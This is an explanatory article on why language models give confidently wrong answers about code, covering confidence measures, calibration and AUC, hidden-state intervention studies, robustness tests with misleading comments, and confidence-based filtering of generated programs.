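# Confident errors by language models on code tasks

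## What a confident error on a code task is

A confident error on a code task is a wrong answer about a program, or a wrong program, that gets a high score on some measure of the language model's confidence. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and programmers use it to read, write and repair code. Confidence matters because people and software use it to decide which answers to check, so they tend to accept high-scoring wrong answers without reviewing or testing them.

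A few lines of Python are enough to show the problem:

```python
def adjust(n, flag):
    if flag:
        return n + 4
    return n

result = adjust(3, False)
```

The flag is `False`, so Python skips the addition and `result` is 3. Suppose that two models read this program, face the question of what the call returns, and both reply 7, as if the flag had been true. Before replying, each model gave every possible answer a probability. In this invented case only four digits matter:

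| Digit | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, counts one error for each model and misses a difference that a user would want to know about. The second model had the correct digit close behind the wrong one, so anybody who saw its numbers would run the program before relying on the 7. Somebody who saw the first model's numbers would have no reason to run it. By the measure in the table, only the first reply is a confident error.

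### From program text to a probability

Software splits a program's text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Such a model is usually a transformer, which is a stack of layers. Transformers usually have 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to the vector at every position, using information from that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the example, the hidden states of most interest are those at the last position before the reply, because there the model can draw on the whole program,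 including the value of the flag, and the next token is the answer.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The usual name for these scores is logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function makes probabilities out of them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. The second model's column in the table comes from a four-word example in a later draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), with digits in place of the words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The first model's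 column comes from scores of 5.0, 1.8, 0.0 and −1.0. The top score leads the runner-up by 3.2, which makes the top token about 25 times as likely as the runner-up.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always leads to the same reply. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, which depend on a setting called the temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the second model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.95, the same as the first model at a temperature of 1, even though the second model's scores have not changed. Probabilities from two models are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

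### Predicting an output and writing a program

The question about `adjust` is an example of output prediction, in which a model must give a program's result without running it. The best-known benchmark for this task, CRUXEval, contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Grading is simple because running the program yields one correct value.

Current models do well on short cases, at least when they can write out their reasoning first. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested seven model settings on 400 cases from contest programs, textbook algorithms and a library routine. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol got 46.2% of the shorter runs right with reasoning off and 93.0% with reasoning set to high. The high-reasoning score fell to 77.0% with an input that made the same programs run longer, and to 65.5% when the question was about the values of variables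 partway through a loop. The benchmark keeps one reply per task and marks it right or wrong, so its scores don't show whether the 28 high-reasoning errors on the shorter runs look like the first model's 7 or the second's.

In code generation, the model receives a description and writes the program. Many different programs can satisfy one description, so comparing the program with a reference solution would be of little use. Instead, the program is tested on a set of inputs for which the required results are known, called a test suite. "Correct" then means that the program passed those tests, though it may still have a fault that they missed.

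Confidence is also harder to measure for a whole program. In the opening example the answer is one token, so the token's probability is the probability of the answer. A program has many tokens, each with its own probability, which may be high only because the syntax is familiar. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) uses the mean probability of all the tokens the model wrote. It illustrates the weakness of this measure with two programs that CodeLlama wrote for the same task. One compares every pair of elements in a list and passes, while the other compares only neighbours and fails. The mean is about the same for both, because each step in the faulty program is an ordinary thing to write.

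Some evidence suggests that the two tasks draw on different skills. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment with Meta's Code World Model, in which extra training on step-by-step records of Python runs raised output prediction on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software projects, went from 18.6% to 18.4% after further training. This is a single experiment on a small model, but it is a reason not to assume that findings about confident errors in one task hold for the other.

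### Four measures with one name

Token probability is the measure in the table. It requires access to the model's output scores, which many commercial services do not give.

A user without that access can ask the model how confident it is. Confidence stated in words is what the model writes about its own answer, either a number ("90% sure") or a phrase such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats numbers and hedges as separate signals. Both are generated text. The model produces the "90" the same way it produced the 7, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the probability that the 7 had.

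A third approach is to ask the same question many times, with sampling on, and count how often the answers agree. At a temperature of 1, the first model would reply 7 in about 95 runs out of 100 and the second in about 44, so agreement on a one-token answer only estimates the token probability. For longer replies, agreement can be high even when each reply is improbable, because a model can reach the same result through many different texts. Under greedy decoding, every run gives the same answer, so the count is uninformative.

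The last measure is concentration inside the model, in the layers before the output. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states from successive layers into a prompt without the program and let the model's remaining layers produce a digit. When states from the late layers keep favouring one digit, the model's internal state is concentrated on it. Like `adjust`, their test programs are short, have a single-digit answer, and end with a comment that breaks off just where the digit should come. The method needs the model's weights, and the study used sixteen publicly released models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

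These measures can disagree about the same answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 models on eight classification tasks. Averages over whole tasks and settings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48. On individual questions, which matter most to someone deciding whether to trust a reply, the average correlation was only 0.135. Stated confidence is usually the higher of the two. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), it was 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same items, and the worst failures combined very confident wording with probability spread across different first tokens. The second model in the opening example would behave like this if it added "I am certain" to its 7.

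Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence models express is inconsistent across answer formats. They put factual and mathematical questions to five small models in three formats. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Another format gave one point for a right answer, deducted two for a wrong one and gave zero for passing. Under these rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

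In the same experiment, the correlation between stated confidence and a reading of the hidden states was 0.086, close to none. Agreement between repeated runs matched the hidden-state reading moderately well, but this is less impressive given that the classifier behind that reading was trained to predict whether repeated answers would differ.

None of these comparisons used code, so their figures may not carry over to programs, but the need to name the measure still applies. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide, and shows that which is better can change with the measurement method even when the answers stay the same.

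### Calibration and AUC

Calibration is one of two properties that decide how useful a confidence score is. It measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If four answers each have a confidence of 0.75, the score is perfectly calibrated when three are right and too high by 0.50 when only one is. For larger sets, researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

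A language model's calibration depends on the confidence measure and the task. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) tested two measures for GPT-3.5, the total probability of the generated text and the average probability per token. On writing short functions, the total had a calibration error of 0.63 and the average 0.23. On completing single lines, the total had the lower error, 0.15 compared with 0.46.

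AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting one half, as in the formula in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026). A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.99 and 0.96, and two wrong ones have 0.97 and 0.90. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, the exception being 0.96 and 0.97, so the AUC is 0.75. Calibration is very poor, since the average confidence is 0.955 and half the answers are wrong.

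Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The four answers at 0.75, three of them right, are perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder case in practice. On 842 questions, stated confidence, adjusted to match observed accuracy, had about half the calibration error of agreement between runs (0.037 against 0.070). Its error was low because it stayed close to the overall success rate on nearly every question, and it was only about half as good as agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones.

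Confident errors can occur even when the AUC is respectable. A cut-off of 0.95, the kind of filter that selective prediction uses, would accept the wrong answer at 0.97 along with both right ones. There is also no natural point at which confidence becomes "high". Rathnasuriya and Yang set no universal threshold, because typical scores vary between models and measures. They ask instead whether failing programs score about as well as passing ones.

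Calibration and AUC describe sets of answers. Chen and colleagues introduced two terms for what happens inside a model when it produces a single wrong answer. In both cases, the correct digit never reaches a form that the model's remaining layers can use. The answer is misresolved if the late layers concentrate on a wrong digit, and unresolved if they concentrate on no digit at all. The table at the start contains only output probabilities, so it cannot show whether either term fits the two replies of 7.

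## Why models settle on a wrong answer

To find out why a model gives a wrong answer, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. For code, some alter the model's hidden states partway through the layers, while others alter the program, usually in ways that do not affect its output. Experiments on hidden states come closer to explaining the mechanism, but they cover toy programs and small open models. Experiments on programs cover larger models and more realistic code, but they mostly measure accuracy, which does not show whether the model was confident in its wrong answers.

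### Bringing back an earlier hidden state

Chen and colleagues studied hidden states in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open 28-layer model from Alibaba. At each layer, they used two methods to read a digit from the hidden state at the last position before the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained for that layer, picks the digit directly from the state. Context-stripped decoding transfers the state into a prompt without the program and takes the digit the model then gives. The model reaches joint correctness at the first layer where both methods give the right digit. If it reaches joint correctness and ends on the right answer, the answer is resolved. If it reaches joint correctness but still ends on a wrong answer, the answer is overprocessed.

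In such cases the later layers seem to have spoiled a right answer. If so, giving the model back its hidden state from the layer of joint correctness should repair some of the errors. The test had three steps:

1. The researchers ran the program through the model and saved the hidden state from the layer of joint correctness.
2. They ran the same prompt again and, two layers after that layer, mixed the saved state into the current one: new state = 0.7 × current state + 0.3 × saved state.
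3. The remaining layers processed the mixture, and the digit with the highest score counted as the answer.

Mixing the saved state into the current one repaired 47.8% of overprocessed answers on average, ranging from 36.7% for nested function calls to 67.3% for programs that only pass a value along. Replacing the current state entirely with the saved one repaired only 10.4%. The saved vector is much shorter than the vectors that later layers normally receive, and scaling it up to the usual length raised the rate to 31.5%. Mixing it in later also worked less well, repairing an average of about 35% at four layers after joint correctness and 26% at six.

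As a control, Chen and colleagues applied the same mixture to answers that were already right. About 77% stayed right, but only 15 of 25 did for arithmetic programs, so the procedure breaks many right answers as well as repairing wrong ones. Only the ten digits counted as possible answers after the repair, whereas in another sample 28 of 112 overprocessed answers were not digits. Excluding everything but digits could make some of those answers right even if the saved state had no effect. The 47.8% may therefore overestimate how often later layers cause the errors. The procedure also cannot fix answers in practice, because finding the layer of joint correctness requires knowing the right answer.

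A related test moved the saved state into a neutral prompt containing only a request for the value of `x`. The model then gave the right digit in 20 to 44% of cases, depending on the type of program, compared with 3 to 18% for states from two to eight layers earlier. Some of this difference is expected, since the researchers chose the layer because a very similar transfer had succeeded there. The low success rate is perhaps more surprising, given that the prompt and scoring had changed only slightly.

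Unresolved answers never reach joint correctness, so Chen and colleagues took the saved state from the first layer where the probe alone was right. They mixed it into one of the last few layers, in the same proportions. This gave the right answer in 22 to 38% of cases, with the highest rate for programs that branch. When they did the same to answers that were already right, 84 to 100% stayed right. They conclude that many unresolved answers are unfinished computations, and that the remaining 62 to 78% are probably due to things the model cannot do.

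The control is much better here, but there are two reasons to be careful with the repair rate. First, an answer can count as unresolved and still be right, as were 17.7% of all answers that never reached joint correctness. The selection rule Chen and colleagues describe does not exclude these, so some "repaired" answers may have been right already. Second, the saved state may come from a layer where the probe was right by luck. There are 28 layers in which the probe could hit the right digit, and for at least half the programs of every type, the first hit comes in one of the first three, where the probe is still often wrong. The researchers reply that the probe's confidence in the right digit is already above chance at the average first hit. Mixing in a state from an unrelated program would have been a useful further control, because any disturbance will turn some wrong digits into right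 ones.

Chen and colleagues report no such intervention on misresolved answers, the confident errors in their scheme, where the late layers concentrate on a wrong digit. Their method seems to allow it, because their four categories include only programs for which the probe finds the right digit at some layer, so there is always a state to save and mix back in. If doing so repaired misresolved answers about as often as unresolved ones, the two would probably have a similar cause. Without that test, we don't know whether a right answer is still recoverable when the model has settled on a wrong one.

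The overprocessed answers are a poor substitute for confident errors because their digit probabilities tend to spread out again in the late layers, a sign of growing uncertainty. The failures with the best causal evidence are thus often not the most confident ones.

### How late layers overwrite the right digit

Chen and colleagues also looked for the layer at which overprocessed answers go wrong. They took 84 answers where the model gave a wrong digit and applied its output matrix to the hidden state after every layer, as though that layer were the last. This gave scores for the right and wrong digits at each layer. The right digit was typically available by about layer 8. In 82 of the answers, there was a clear layer from which the wrong digit stayed ahead. That layer was between 22 and 27 in 65 of them, and was most often layer 22.

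A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward part, also called the MLP, transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their output to the hidden state, so how much each contributed to the wrong digit's lead can be calculated. Attention contributed more in 53 answers and the feed-forward part in 29. At layer 22, attention contributed more every time.

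These counts show where the change happens but not that attention causes it. To test that, the researchers removed from attention's output only the component that favours the wrong digit over the right one. This corrected nine or ten (17 to 19%) of the 53 answers they had attributed to attention. The same removal from the feed-forward part corrected five (9.4%), and removing a random component corrected none. The random control shows that a disturbance of this kind does not fix answers by accident, but the difference between attention and the feed-forward part rests on very few cases. Most answers stayed wrong because, according to Chen and colleagues, other late layers rebuild the wrong digit after one layer's contribution is removed.

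Late overwriting appeared in all 16 models studied, but the part of the layer responsible varied. It was mostly attention in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and mostly the feed-forward part in the Llama models and DeepSeek-Coder. There is apparently no single mechanism that a developer could switch off in every model.

### The same arithmetic with and without a loop

One comparison combines the two kinds of experiment, with a change to the program and a change to the model's internals. Here is a small program of the type involved:

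```python
x, y = 2, 5
for i in range(3):
    x, y = y, x + 1
```

And here is the same computation written out:

```python
x, y = 2, 5
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
x, y = y, x + 1
```

Both versions leave `x` at 6. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B does better on the first, even though the second may look easier because it has no loop to track. Chen and colleagues examined 107 matched pairs like this one. The two versions looked nearly the same inside the model up to layer 21. After that, the right digit's score rose more in the loop version, and by layer 26 it was 2.76 higher than in the version without a loop. With all other scores equal, that difference multiplies the odds of the right digit by about 16. The feed-forward part of the late layers produced the extra score.

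The researchers then took 70 pairs where the model had got the written-out version wrong, and copied the feed-forward output of layers 25 and 26 from the loop version into the written-out one. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the right digit's score and corrected 13 of the 70 answers (18.6%).

The controls make this result less impressive. They involved only layer 26, so they should be compared with copying the loop twin's feed-forward output at that layer alone, which closed 59.8% of the gap and corrected one answer. Feed-forward output from a random other program closed 29.5%, and attention output from the loop twin closed 10.9%. Neither corrected any answers. The loop twin also has the same answer as the program receiving its output, so copying may simply bring the answer along. The experiment shows where the model writes the right digit more strongly when there is a loop, but not why a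 loop should help. A donor with the same answer but a different computation would help separate the effect of the answer from that of the computation.

Writing out the loop mainly produces more unresolved answers. The misresolved share hardly changes (9.5% with the loop and 10.4% without), so the loop's effect explains little about confident errors. The same model may therefore lose track of a computation for one reason and settle on a wrong result for another.

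### Misleading text and irrelevant code

Altering the program works on any model, including those whose weights are not public. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and from LiveCodeBench, which uses solutions that people submitted to a programming site. The researchers altered each program in seven ways and ran the altered versions to confirm that they still worked. The models then had to predict the output, at first without writing out any reasoning.

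| Change to the program | Average drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Longer but equivalent conditions | 1.6 |
| Generic names for functions and variables | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant code | 6.5 |
| All three of these together | 14.0 |
| A plausible but false hint about the result | 11.1 |
| False messages in print statements | 13.3 |
| False comments throughout | 13.5 |

In the `adjust` example, a false hint might be a comment that the function always adds 4 and uses the flag only for logging. A model that relied on the comment would answer 7.

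Two results support the idea that models rely on the words in a program as well as its logic. Replacing names with generic ones lowered scores by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where the original names were meaningful, but by only 2.4 on CRUXEval, where most names were already generic. False hints also lowered scores more on LiveCodeBench, whose programs are more complex (17.8 points, against 7.1 on CRUXEval). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models on the unaltered test, lost 32 points there. Lam and colleagues suggest that models rely more on a hint when they can't work out the task themselves.

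Comments are there to explain code, and a human reader would also give them some weight, so it can be reasonable for a model to trust them. To see whether this explained the errors, the researchers told three models to ignore comments. GPT-4o, answering directly, got 64.5% right on the clean LiveCodeBench programs, 45.7% with false comments, and 45.9% with false comments and the instruction to ignore them. The instruction helped more when models reasoned in writing. DeepSeek-V3's score with false comments rose from 70.2% to 82.1%, still ten points below its score on clean programs. Reasonable trust in comments therefore doesn't fully explain the errors, because the models could not set the comments aside when told to, at least not without working through the code in writing.

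Written reasoning generally helped. The published version, *CodeCrash*, reports an average loss of 23.2% of the original accuracy for direct answers and 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. The benefit was largest for false hints, where the loss fell from 19.7% to 6.2%, and smallest for print statements, where it fell from 23.6% to 19.6%. Print statements are part of the execution, so a model that goes through the program line by line encounters the false messages, and Lam and colleagues observed that models often worked them into their reasoning.

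OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which are trained to reason at length, lost less than two points even when all the structural changes were combined. This suggests that untidy code alone may not be a lasting problem. False hints on LiveCodeBench lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 0.6 points and QwQ-32B's by 1.0. More reasoning made o3-mini easier to mislead, as it lost 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high one. All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the size of these drops may not hold for current models.

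None of these figures measures confidence, so they don't show whether a false comment makes a model confident in its wrong answer. The closest evidence is a count of words such as "hmm" and "wait" in a single reply by QwQ-32B. The model worked out the right output, then expressed doubt about it because of the false hint, and eventually wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. That reply shows uncertainty rather than a confident error.

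Reply length, however, weakly suggests that a conflict between text and code may not always make a model hesitate. As Lam and colleagues added more false comments to the CRUXEval programs, QwQ-32B's average reasoning grew from 1,391 to 1,814 tokens. Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to go step by step, wrote slightly less, 275 tokens instead of 295. The researchers think Qwen2.5-72B sometimes jumped to a conclusion without going through the code properly. But the drop in its reply length is small, and length does not measure confidence.

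### Which explanations fit a confident error

Reliance on surface cues (names, comments and other text that describes the code) has the strongest support as a cause of wrong answers in general, but it cannot fully explain misresolved answers. The test programs of Chen and colleagues use names picked at random from a pool of common words such as `process` and `total`, and contain very little text that could mislead. Even so, 8.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's answers were misresolved. It is not yet known whether misleading text would raise that share, but this would be easy to test by adding false comments to the same programs.

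A model might also copy a digit that happens to be in the program. Some of the evidence for this measures concentration inside the model. Chen and colleagues added unused arguments to programs that only pass a value along, which gave the model more digits to copy. The misresolved share rose from 1.1% with no unused arguments to 8.4% with two per function. But in programs where functions also change the value, the share fell from 6.5% to 2.0% with the same addition. Perhaps copying matters mainly when the right answer is a digit in the program and the model has to pick it out. These shares do not show whether the wrong digits came from the unused arguments.

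Some indirect evidence also supports copying. Attention, the part of a layer that can fetch a value from elsewhere in the program, often puts the wrong digit ahead in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's overprocessed answers. The irrelevant code in the tests by Lam and colleagues included global variables with the same names as local ones, which could easily lead a model to copy the wrong value. But the tests also added dead branches and functions that never run, so the 6.5-point drop, which is in accuracy only, cannot be attributed to the variables alone.

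Habit is harder to assess. A model may have seen `+` used for addition, or a flag used to switch something on, so often that it gives the usual reading even where the program requires a different one. The direct test is to give a familiar operator a new meaning and see whether the model follows the new rule, which neither Chen and colleagues nor Lam and colleagues did. Lam and colleagues rewrote conditions in unusual ways but kept their meaning, and the small drop of 1.6 points suggests that unfamiliar wording alone has little effect.

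The result that most suggests habit comes from programs that test true-or-false flags. Their misresolved share, which again measures concentration, was 18.5%, against 6.5% for programs that compare numbers. A model that expects flags to be on would make this kind of mistake, and would answer 7 to the opening example. But some of the flag programs reverse a flag before testing it, so the model may instead have lost track of the flag's current value.

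Slips in calculation don't explain the misresolved answers very well. If every step risked a slip that the model then treated as correct, longer calculations should produce more misresolved answers. But in the arithmetic programs of Chen and colleagues, the misresolved share fell from 15.1% with two steps to 8.0% with four, even though the model got far fewer answers right. The share was 17.5% for programs with only addition and 6.4% for those that mixed addition and multiplication. The researchers suggest that the model "expects" to succeed at easy sums, but they did not test this. Alternatively, one slip in a short sum may leave a definite wrong number, while several slips in a long one leave nothing definite. Loops written out line by line are evidence against both ideas, because their misresolved share rose from 7.3% with two rounds to 14.3% with four.

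A simple lack of capacity does not fit these results either. The unresolved share fell from 44.3% in the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model (0.5 billion parameters) to 14.0% in the largest (14 billion). The misresolved share was 3.5% in the smallest model, 8.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.7% in the largest. Larger models finish more of their computations, but in this family at least, they did not become steadily less likely to settle on a wrong digit.

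## What output confidence reveals about wrong programs

The obvious use for a confidence score is selective prediction, which means accepting the answers that score above a threshold and withholding the rest. How well this works depends on how many of the errors look uncertain. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Half of the wrong answers have scores just like those of the right ones, and the other half look uncertain. A filter rejects 10% of everything that looks confident and 90% of the uncertain errors:

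| | Before the filter | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 720 |
| Confident errors | 100 | 90 |
| Uncertain errors | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 |

Filtering by confidence lowers the share of errors from 20% to 12.2% (100 of 820), and 90 of the 100 remaining errors are confident. A stricter threshold would hardly help, because even a filter that caught every uncertain error and rejected nothing else would leave 100 errors among 900 answers, or 11.1%. Raising the threshold further would remove correct answers and confident errors in equal proportion, so rejecting half of the 900 would leave 50 errors among 450, which is still 11.1%.

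The same reasoning puts a ceiling on AUC, which depends on how often wrong answers rank as riskier than right ones. Let m be the share of errors whose scores follow the same distribution as those of right answers. Such an error ranks as riskier than a right answer half the time, by luck. At best, the remaining errors always rank as riskier. The highest possible AUC is therefore

m × ½ + (1 − m) × 1 = 1 − m/2

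In the example, m is one half, so the ceiling is 0.75. The formula also gives the largest m that fits a measured AUC, which is 2 × (1 − AUC). With an AUC of 0.70, up to 60% of errors could look just like right answers. The actual share may be smaller, because the same AUC could come from errors that all look slightly uncertain. Some errors also look more confident than right answers, and these can push the AUC below the ceiling.

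### Twenty-three scores for four code models

Rathnasuriya and Yang looked for a score that separates working programs from failing ones. They had four open models (CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder) write Python for three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain 164 and 378 short function-writing tasks with extended tests, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that make heavy use of software libraries. They computed 17 scores for each finished program. Some use token probabilities, some compare up to ten samples for the same task, and two come from a language model acting as a judge. Six more scores come from the model's state after it has processed the task and before it writes any code.

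For several models, too few BigCodeBench programs passed to give a stable AUC, so the comparison covers the other two benchmarks. These are the best results from the 17 scores:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.670 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.632 | 0.696 |
| OpenCoder | 0.640 | 0.660 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.681 | 0.629 |

By the formula above, these figures are consistent with between 61% and 80% of failing programs looking just like passing ones. They are also slightly optimistic, because they come from the best of 17 scores, picked in hindsight, while a user has to choose in advance. The best score for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, which is based on how much the program's probability depends on the prompt, was no better than guessing for CodeLlama (0.506). The judge scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.63.

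For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, a score taken before the model wrote anything identified wrong programs better (AUC 0.70) than any score taken afterwards. Because no program existed yet, the early score could only reflect features of the task, such as its difficulty or an unclear description. Some of the later scores' AUC may also come from detecting hard tasks rather than faulty programs. In most other settings, early scores reached an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.62.

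### The least certain tokens

The average token probability of CodeLlama's programs on HumanEval+ was 0.962 when they passed and 0.956 when they failed. No model had a gap above 0.012 on that benchmark. One reason is that a single low-probability token barely changes the average over a whole program. In a program of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, lowering one token's probability to 0.50 reduces the average over all tokens from 0.990 to 0.988, but reduces the average over the five least probable tokens from 0.990 to 0.892.

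Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore also averaged only the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the average was 0.703 for passing programs and 0.651 for failing ones. The gap is larger, but scores within each group typically differ from the group's average by about 0.08, so the groups still overlap heavily. If both had bell-shaped distributions, the AUC would be about 0.68. For OpenCoder on MBPP+, the gap was 0.008, which could easily be chance. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, gave similar results.

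*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) got better results from the least certain tokens. It tested five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, scoring each program by the average entropy at its five most uncertain positions. For Qwen3-14B, this score had an average AUC of 0.728 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.657 for entropy averaged over the whole program. Its AUC ranged from 0.813 on introductory contest problems to 0.570 on MBPP. Two of the other models had lower averages, 0.673 for Devstral-Small and 0.588 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Entropy in the comments alone had an AUC of 0.375 for Qwen3-14B, which means its failing programs tended to have more confident comments than its passing ones.

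Commercial models gave higher figures in Python. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5 on 1,711 problems. A score that uses only the most uncertain token had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.80 on Python contest problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 91% of these problems, the score had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the average token probability. The most uncertain token was less informative in Java (0.63 to 0.67) and in the database language SQL (0.62 to 0.71). Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's rigid syntax may lead to high token probabilities whether or not a query is right.

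These results show that scores need not be weak and that the commonly used averages discard information. But an AUC of 0.80 is still possible when 40% of errors score like right answers. The contest problems also range from easy to hard, so part of the success may again come from spotting hard problems. Comparing passing and failing programs for the same problem would show how much. Scores from repeated runs did better, reaching 0.87 in the same experiments and above 0.8 for four models in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026).

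### Failing programs that look safer

On BigCodeBench, two of the models that Rathnasuriya and Yang studied were more confident in failing programs than in passing ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. CodeLlama's least confident tokens averaged 0.602 in passing programs and 0.730 in failing ones, and Qwen2.5-Coder's averaged 0.455 and 0.574. The averages over all tokens were also higher for the failing programs.

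Selecting the programs with the highest confidence was worse than selecting at random. Of CodeLlama's 1,140 programs, 75 passed. None of the 285 programs in the quarter with the highest average confidence passed, whereas a random quarter would have included about 19 that did. None of the most confident tenth of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed either.

Both models failed more than 90% of these tasks, so this is an extreme setting, and the failures look unusual. The least probable tokens in CodeLlama's failing programs had a mean probability of 0.730 but a median of 0.668, which suggests that some of these programs had very high probabilities throughout. Repetitive text can produce this pattern because repeated tokens are easy to predict. Rathnasuriya and Yang do not describe the programs, so they may be plausible code with a hidden fault or output that a simple check would catch. DeepSeek-Coder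 and OpenCoder, which passed 21% and 24% of the tasks, did not show this reversal.

On MBPP+, filtering by average token probability helped some models:

| Model | All programs that pass | Most confident quarter or tenth that pass |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 46.0% | 65.8% (tenth) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9% | 80.0% (quarter) |
| OpenCoder | 71.2% | 67.4% (quarter), 71.1% (tenth) |

A tenth of MBPP+ is only 38 programs, so each program changes the figure by 2.6 points. Still, OpenCoder wrote the most working programs and gained nothing from the filter, so a model can evidently be good at writing code without being able to flag its own failures.

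Training can raise a model's confidence without improving how well that confidence separates passing programs from failing ones. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+ before and after instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests. In OpenCoder, the average token probability of failing programs rose from 0.869 to 0.922. The average for passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the AUC hardly changed (0.523 before, 0.509 after). DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failing programs, but its AUC improved from 0.439, where failing programs tended to have slightly higher confidence than passing ones, to 0.565. A confidence threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore not suit the next.

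### Why recalibration leaves the order unchanged

When a model's confidence is too high, developers can correct it afterwards. They take answers they have already checked, fit a curve that maps confidence to the observed success rate, and apply that curve to new answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve and requires only that it never goes down.

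In the four-answer example used to explain AUC at the start, the right answers had confidences of 0.99 and 0.96, and the wrong ones had 0.97 and 0.90. A curve might turn these into 0.58 and 0.52 for the right answers, and 0.54 and 0.36 for the wrong ones. The average is now 0.50, which matches the share of right answers. But the wrong answer that had 0.97 still ranks above the right one that had 0.96, and the AUC is still 0.75. Any curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order, so a user who accepts the top half accepts the same answers as before.

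Isotonic regression can create ties where its fitted curve is flat, which may shift the AUC slightly. A decreasing curve would reverse the ranking of programs. This could help in a case like CodeLlama's on BigCodeBench, but high confidence would then be treated as a sign that a program is wrong.

Rathnasuriya and Yang found this combination of better probabilities and little new information. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. On MBPP+, Platt scaling cut the Brier score of CodeLlama's average token probability from 0.459 to 0.248. A forecast that ignores the programs does just as well. Since 46% of them pass, giving every program a probability of 0.46 has a Brier score of 0.46 × 0.54, which is also 0.248. On BigCodeBench the score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, again about the same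 as a constant forecast. The best result for any model on MBPP+ was only 4.1% better than a constant forecast.

Recalibration is still useful because it prevents false reassurance, although it cannot identify which programs are wrong. If every CodeLlama program ends up with a probability near 0.46, none would pass a threshold of 0.95, and the user learns that they all need testing.

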